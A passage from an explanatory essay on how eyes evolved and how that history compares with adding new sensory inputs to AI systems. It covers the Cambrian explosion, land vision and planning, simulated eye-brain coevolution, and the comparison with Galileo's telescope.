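The fossils fit Parker's idea less well. The oldest known fossils with well-developed eyes are trilobites from about 521 million years ago, when the explosion was well under way. Burrows had already become more varied by then, and small holes in some shells from before the Cambrian suggest that predators already existed. Parker's defenders can answer that eyes may be older, since soft eyes rarely fossilize, but that makes the hypothesis hard to test. Other researchers propose that rising oxygen levels or changes in the genes that control body plans caused the explosion.

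Many groups that arose at this time, such as the shellfish called brachiopods, never had good eyes. Only about six of the more than thirty main animal groups have eyes that form an image. Those six contain about 95% of known species, which seems to favour Parker, but most of those species are insects, which have other advantages such as flight.

### Seeing further on land

Animals began moving from water to land about 385 million years ago. In 2017 Malcolm MacIver, a neuroscientist and engineer, and his colleagues measured the eye sockets of fossil fish and early four-limbed animals and found that eyes had nearly tripled in size before the animals lived on land. Bigger eyes would have helped little under water, where light fades quickly, but a lot when an animal looked out over the surface as a crocodile does. MacIver's team calculated that larger eyes and a view through air together increased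 the volume in which an animal could see objects about a millionfold.

MacIver thinks this made planning worthwhile. A fish that sees a predator one body length away has to react immediately, while an animal that sees one across a valley has time to compare several routes. In 2020 Ugurcan Mugan and MacIver tested the idea in simulations of prey trying to reach safety without being caught. When the prey could see far and the landscape mixed open ground with cover, as a savanna does, those that planned ahead did much better than those that acted on habit. Planning helped little in open surroundings like mid-water.

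The simulations show that long sight can reward planning under the right conditions, but not that it produced planning in actual animals. Frogs and lizards have been able to see far on land for hundreds of millions of years without evolving the large forebrains of mammals and birds. Octopuses, which live in water, carry coconut shells to use as shelter later. If long sight helped planning evolve, it did so very slowly and only in some of the animals that had it.

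### Simulations in which eyes and brains evolve together

Researchers can vary the eye and the brain separately in a computer simulation, which they can't do with fossils. In *What if Eye...?* (2025), Kushagra Tiwary, Aaron Young and colleagues gave simulated agents genes for the number, position and optics of their eyes and for the size of the neural network that processed the images. Each agent learned by trial and error during its life, and the most successful passed on their genes with small changes.

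The task determined which eyes evolved. Agents that had to navigate a maze evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, somewhat like an insect's compound eyes, while agents that had to tell kinds of objects apart evolved sharp, camera-like eyes. Lenses evolved because they can make an image both bright and sharp. Without a lens, a small opening gives a sharp but dim image, and a large one gives a bright but blurred image.

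When the eye provided too little detail, enlarging the network stopped helping after a point. On harder tasks, sharper eyes and larger networks evolved together. These results count against the view that better processing alone is always enough. But the agents started with no knowledge and got all their information through their eyes, whereas a language model has been trained on people's descriptions of what they saw.

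Box jellyfish suggest that eyes can be very useful for particular tasks without making an animal noticeably more intelligent in other ways. They have 24 eyes, some with lenses, but no central brain. They use their eyes to avoid obstacles and stay near the mangrove roots where they find food.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Evolution had to build an eye through small changes, each useful at the time, over hundreds of thousands of generations. But engineers can attach a finished encoder to a language model in one project and copy the result to thousands of machines. The slow effects of eyes on brains therefore don't imply that a new input would take long to affect an AI system.

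A developer who can afford it can also retrain the whole network from scratch, while an adult who gains hearing for the first time can't go back to infancy. This matters because late inputs can cause problems in both cases, as the experiments on "vision laziness" suggested.

The history of science is also a limited guide because the people who used each instrument already had general intelligence. When Galileo saw four points of light change places beside Jupiter, he already understood orbits, could decide when to look again, and could argue about the result with other astronomers. A camera attached to a telescope can record the picture but can do none of these things. Today's AI systems fall between Galileo and the camera. They can state far more facts about astronomy than Galileo could, but many of the models described earlier did badly when they had to combine facts from text, sound and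 pictures. The telescope's quick success is a better guide to what a new input might do for a system that can already reason from it than to whether the input would teach a system to reason.

Galileo's telescope also showed him things nobody had ever seen. An ordinary camera mostly shows a language model things people have already described, so a closer comparison would be an instrument whose readings are new to everyone. Human scientists could use that instrument too, and any discoveries they published would soon reach AI systems as text.
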